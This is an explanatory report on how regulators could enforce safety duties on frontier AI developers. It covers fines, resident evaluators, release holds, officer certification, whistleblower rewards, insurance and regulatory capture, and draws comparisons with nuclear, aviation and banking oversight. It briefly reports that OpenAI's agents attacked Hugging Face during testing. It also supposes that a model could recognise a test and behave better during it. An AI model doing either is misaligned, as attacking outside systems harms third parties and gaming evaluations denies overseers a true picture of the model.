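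On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

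If a new model adds 10% to revenue, as assumed earlier, delaying its release by six weeks would cost Anthropic about $780 million. None of the American fines could justify a delay that expensive, so a developer's safety behaviour depends on more than the penalties it faces.

The reasons for the announcement are harder to establish. It came two weeks after California sued OpenAI and less than a month after an election that made strict federal law more likely. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious accident could have spoiled the sale. Its leaders had warned about the dangers of AI for years and may have acted out of sincere concern. Outsiders cannot separate these motives. A company that expects regulation might act early either to prepare for it or to argue that it is unnecessary.

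The pause may also do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated a median delay of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. The estimate does not cover whether the six weeks improve security, which was the pause's stated purpose. No regulator set the conditions for ending the pause, and Anthropic can shorten it at any time, just as PG&E could change its own shutoff rules.

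## Which enforcement designs would change behaviour at frontier AI developers

Anthropic's pause binds only Anthropic, and its leaders can end it whenever they want. Members of Congress spent the second half of 2026 drafting rules that would bind every large developer, and Amodei published his own principles for such a law. None of the bills has passed, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though sponsors can reintroduce them. The drafts contain most of the tools that authorities have tried on banks, plus a few that resemble the supervision of nuclear plants and aircraft makers.

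### Daily fines and turnover-based fines

On 24 September 2026 the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, and developers that broke its standards could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). Developers would also have to share new models with the government before release (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

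Two other bills set a minimum daily fine instead of a maximum. Under a bill that Warner introduced in July, a developer that had not given the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley with fines of at least $1 million a day. A minimum makes it harder for a regulator to settle for a small sum, as prosecutors often did in the bribery cases that Haugh and McCartney studied.

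Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue gains $500 million by skipping a legally required test and releasing its model six weeks early. The table shows how much of that gain it would keep on average if authorities caught such shortcuts every time, half the time or one time in ten.

| Consequence | Caught every time | Caught half the time | Caught one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
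| $1 million penalty | $499 million | $499.5 million | $499.9 million |
| $250,000 a day for 42 days ($10.5 million) | $489.5 million | $494.8 million | $499 million |
| 3% of turnover ($300 million) | $200 million | $350 million | $470 million |
| Six weeks off the market once caught | $0 | $250 million | $450 million |
| No release until the regulator has the test result | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If a developer has an even chance of being caught, a fine of 3% of annual turnover costs it only $150 million on average, so the shortcut remains very profitable. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be 5% of turnover if detection were certain, 10% at even odds, and 50% if authorities caught one shortcut in ten. Britain's Online Safety Act already allows fines of 10%.

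At $250,000 a day, the Schatz and Warner bill's fine for a single violation would take 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to reach $500 million. To reach that sum in 42 days, the board would have to count 48 separate violations. Daily fines are much better suited to penalising unfinished repairs. UBS Financial Services made no changes to its monitoring for about three years after its $14.5 million settlement in 2018. At the bill's rate, that delay would have cost it about $270 million. But FinCEN didn't know about the delay, and a daily fine gives a company no reason to hurry if it expects nobody to notice.

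California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set some fines as a percentage of the cost of computing power, according to the National Law Review. Such fines could be large even for a developer that has little revenue, if it spends heavily on training. However, the cost of training is a poor measure of what a developer gains by neglecting safety, and a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would also face a smaller maximum fine.

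Small fines improved compliance at the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, where complying was fairly cheap. Filing an incident report or answering a regulator's questions on time also costs a developer little, unless the answer would invite a lawsuit. The proposed fines are probably large enough to enforce duties like these, but they are far too small to enforce a duty that delays a release.

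### Evaluators inside the company

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies five principles in Amodei's November essay: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and slower development overall.

Amodei explained in his September essay why evaluators are needed. Anthropic's own safety reports already run to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. METR has already been given deep access to test OpenAI's internal monitoring, but a developer can refuse such a test or limit it.

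American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put at least two at every site. Its rules require plants to give inspectors an office and the same access as plant employees, and forbid staff from spreading word that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch. They cannot issue fines, but they report to an agency that can shut the plant down.

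No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since the programme expanded. Operators also changed their training, equipment and management after 1979, so this record can't be attributed to inspectors alone.

Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the site. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the decision.

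The plant stayed closed for two years, until the NRC allowed it to restart. The owner paid a $5.45 million fine to the agency and $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. The closure cost the owner roughly $600 million, about 18 times the two penalties combined.

An evaluator at an AI developer would in some ways have a harder job than a reactor inspector. Reactors change little over decades, and inspectors know what a healthy one looks like, whereas developers replace their models every few months and nobody has agreed on what an adequate safety test contains. Evaluators would also need access to training runs, internal messages and the logs of AI agents, all of which are commercially valuable. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry has objected to audits in a House draft because they could expose trade secrets.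 Using government evaluators would partly answer that objection, because it is a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority.

The House draft relies on private auditors licensed by the government, as does its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Who chooses and pays those auditors could matter more than their qualifications. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment covering 473 factories, published in 2013, they assigned auditors to about half of the factories at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings.

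Under the usual system, auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the experiment were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. PwC reported favourably on Facebook under the usual kind of arrangement, in which the company hires its own assessor. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports to Congress on whether auditors remain independent of the industry, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. Assigning auditors at random would probably do more than these reports.

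If evaluators raised the chance of detection in the worked example from one in ten to nine in ten, the average cost of a 3% fine would rise from $30 million to $270 million, still less than the $500 million gain. A fine of about 5.6% of turnover would then be enough to offset the gain, compared with 50% without evaluators.

### Holds on release and training

A hold forbids a developer to take a step, such as releasing a model, until it has met a condition. It works in the example because a release is public, so the regulator only has to notice that a model is on sale without approval. A regulator that acts only after catching a hidden violation loses this advantage. If it caught half of all shortcuts, it would have to take the model off the market for 12 weeks to cancel the gain from a six-week head start. If it caught one in ten, it would have to do so for 60 weeks, and by then the developer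 would probably have replaced the model.

Several proposals include such a power:

- Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported.
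- Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one, which the secretary could renew, 90 days.
- A bill from members of both parties, including the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
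- Amodei would let the government block risky training. He would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The FAA's limit on 737 output is the best evidence that holds are effective, because it made Boeing responsible for proving that it could build more aircraft safely. But a hold on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. Developers also use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months before releasing them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure rules, so the state receives only confidential summaries. To address these dangers, a hold must cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's orders and Amodei's waiting period would.

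If six weeks are worth $500 million to the developer in the example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost it about $700 million to $1.1 billion. The cost would be lower if every rival had to wait too, because much of the gain comes from releasing first. A developer that pauses alone bears the full cost, so even one that wants to slow down has reason to prefer a law to voluntary restraint.

A fixed waiting period is easy to enforce because no one has to judge whether a model is safe, but it gives the developer no reason to use the time well. If the wait could end only after evaluators finished a list of tests, the developer would have good reason to help them, but the government would have to decide what counts as passing. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass and still be dangerous.

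Holds can also fail because the rules for applying them are vague. In August 2026, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and judged national security risk by opaque standards (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The White House's framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary. A developer that can't tell what would satisfy the regulator may put its effort into lobbying rather than testing.

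Deadlines can cause problems too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs in the United States, has had deadlines for its reviews since 1992. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline ran into safety problems more often than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the result is right, an order that expires after 45 days could push officials to clear a model before they understand it.

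A high threshold could make the power useless. Anthropic's proposed bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Officials would have to predict a disaster of that size before they could act, while the FAA needed only to see that a panel had blown off an aircraft. The FRONTIER Act sets a similarly high bar for emergency orders, but it treats some events as reportable incidents even when nobody was harmed, as the LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Regulators could use those smaller incidents as grounds for a short hold.

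Some critics consider all of this too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree about how much time safety research needs, and the record of banks and aircraft makers is not evidence on that question.

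### Officers who certify compliance

An early draft of SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, according to LegiPlex. Facebook's 2019 settlement put a similar duty on Mark Zuckerberg, and Britain's Senior Managers Regime identifies in advance who is responsible for each area.

The largest American use of certification began in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison. The first chief executive prosecuted under the law was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after he denied knowing about the fraud.

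Perjury requires a knowing lie, so a broad certificate may reward executives for not asking questions. A narrow certificate would make ignorance harder to claim. An officer could certify that staff ran every listed test on the final version of the model before its release, and that the officer had read the results. Many executives covered by Sarbanes-Oxley protect themselves by making subordinates sign too. At an AI developer, this practice could bring a skipped test to the attention of someone who can delay the release.

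Certification could be most useful where a founder controls the company and a fine would take only a small part of their wealth. It would do little about dangers that nobody had thought to include.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know that a developer skipped a test. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is consistent with money encouraging people to come forward.

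Rewards that depend on the fine would do little to encourage reporting under the American state laws. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold for paying rewards, and 30% of it would be $300,000. An employee with several million dollars in unvested shares could lose far more by reporting. Under a 3% fine on the developer in the example, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million. Legislators who want to keep fines low could fund fixed rewards with a levy on developers.

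California's lawmakers also dropped contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. That leaves a gap, because outside firms do some of the testing of new models, and a contractor is easier to replace than an employee.

A reward scheme could attract weak accusations from people hoping for money, and a dishonest informant could take model weights or research secrets along with the evidence. Informants might also wait for a violation to grow, since a larger penalty brings a larger reward. The regulator could reduce these problems by paying only for evidence that leads to a proven breach and cutting the reward for people who delay. The main effect on developers would be a higher chance of detection, even in years when nobody reports anything, because managers planning a shortcut would have to trust everyone who knew about it.

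### Compulsory insurance

The compulsory insurance that Weil proposes for AI developers has a precedent in the nuclear industry, which has had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor site must now have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide who pays for any costs above that total.

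The pool gives each nuclear operator a financial stake in the safety of the others. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect what a plant pays to insure its own property. A pool could suit frontier AI too, because only a few developers train the most capable models and they understand one another's work better than any insurer does. But unlike American electricity companies in 1979, which had regional monopolies, these developers compete fiercely, so they would resist letting rivals inspect them.

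Insurers don't always supervise the companies they cover. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied the policies that protect American directors and officers from lawsuits, and found that insurers did very little monitoring. The insurers charged riskier companies more, but not enough to change how managers behaved.

Nobody has the loss records needed to price a catastrophic AI accident, and in 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. If the law required developers to have insurance, an insurer could stop a model, as a regulator can, by refusing to sell a policy. That would be a serious power to give a private company that doesn't have to explain its decisions. If the law instead required only as much insurance as insurers were willing to sell, developers would still have no financial reason to prevent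 the largest disasters.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan resembles the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by making it expensive for new companies to enter. Audits and evaluators have this effect if they cost every company the same amount. A $20 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 4% of that revenue, but would be a trivial expense for Anthropic or OpenAI.

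Revenue thresholds are the usual way to decide which developers a law covers, and the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act contained one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a revenue threshold can exempt a company that is dangerous before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product. A threshold based on spending would cover such a company and still exempt most start-ups.

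The charge of entrenchment fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. A wait before using a much stronger model hurts the leading company most, because rivals can catch up, so a leader that wanted to entrench itself would be unlikely to choose it. Campaign groups with no stake in Anthropic's success also want mandatory outside audits. In September, the advocacy group ARI and allies such as Public Citizen and Consumer Reports asked senators for safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026).

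A federal act could leave developers with less to fear than they have now if it replaced state enforcement powers with a rarely used emergency order. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, relies on general state law. The draft that Senate negotiators discussed would override state AI laws, and the earlier House draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. ARI and its allies warned senators against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

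Choosing the Commerce Department carries a risk because the department also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in the mid-1970s and gave safety to the NRC. Research on banks supports keeping regulators at a distance from the local economy. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. State officials seemed to be more lenient partly to protect local jobs and lending. California's regulators could face the same temptation, because the state's budget depends heavily on its technology companies.

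### Who could do the work

Placing eight resident evaluators at each of six developers would cost about $29 million a year, assuming a full cost of $600,000 per evaluator. Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than four hours during the third quarter of 2026. Developers could easily pay for the evaluators through a levy, as nuclear plants pay for most of the NRC's budget.

Finding qualified people to oversee AI developers is hard. Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, but experienced AI researchers can earn many times that. Congress lets the main bank regulators set their own, higher pay scales, and could do the same for an AI regulator. Testing groups such as METR already employ some people with the right skills, and the UK government has built its own team of testers. But they all recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers.

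A short-handed regulator may have to rely on the company's own experts. The FAA has long authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf, and in the 737 MAX programme it delegated much of the approval work on the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. AI regulators could face a similar problem, because evaluators will probably use AI models to search millions of pages of agent logs, and the best model for the job may belong to the developer they are checking.

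Money is only one source of capture. Evaluators who spend years in the same offices may come to see problems as the staff do, or hope to join the company later. The NRC's seven-year limit would be too long for an industry that changes this fast, and two years might be better. Evaluators should not own shares in any developer, and should have to wait before working for one, as Justice Department monitors do. Having a second team, with no ties to the first, repeat a few tests without notice would also help, as rechecking readings in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to be accurate.

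### How orders should end

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire unless the commerce secretary renewed them. That is reasonable for an order based on a preliminary judgement, because the government should have to justify continuing it. But if an order punishing a proven breach expired the same way, a developer could benefit from waiting it out. Written conditions for lifting an order, like those the Federal Reserve set for Wells Fargo, would also be harder to bargain away than a fixed term like ZTE's.

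Conditions for AI developers should concern the company's practices rather than one model. If a regulator holds back a model because its developer skipped a test, the developer could abandon that model and release a successor with the same flaw. A better condition would require staff to complete every required test on the next two models, and an outside team to repeat a sample of those tests and get similar results. The regulator could also lift a restriction in steps, as the FAA did when it let Boeing build 42 aircraft a month and later 47. Each step gives the company something to work for, and the regulator can withhold the next one without starting a new case.

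Violations at monitored companies may return to their earlier level after the monitor leaves, so a clean report at the end of an order is weak evidence of lasting change. The regulator could hold back part of the penalty, as Jennings suggests, and decide a year later, after an unannounced inspection, whether the developer has earned the discount. It should also publish its findings when it ends an order, which the Justice Department did not do when it released Glencore early from one of its monitors in 2025.
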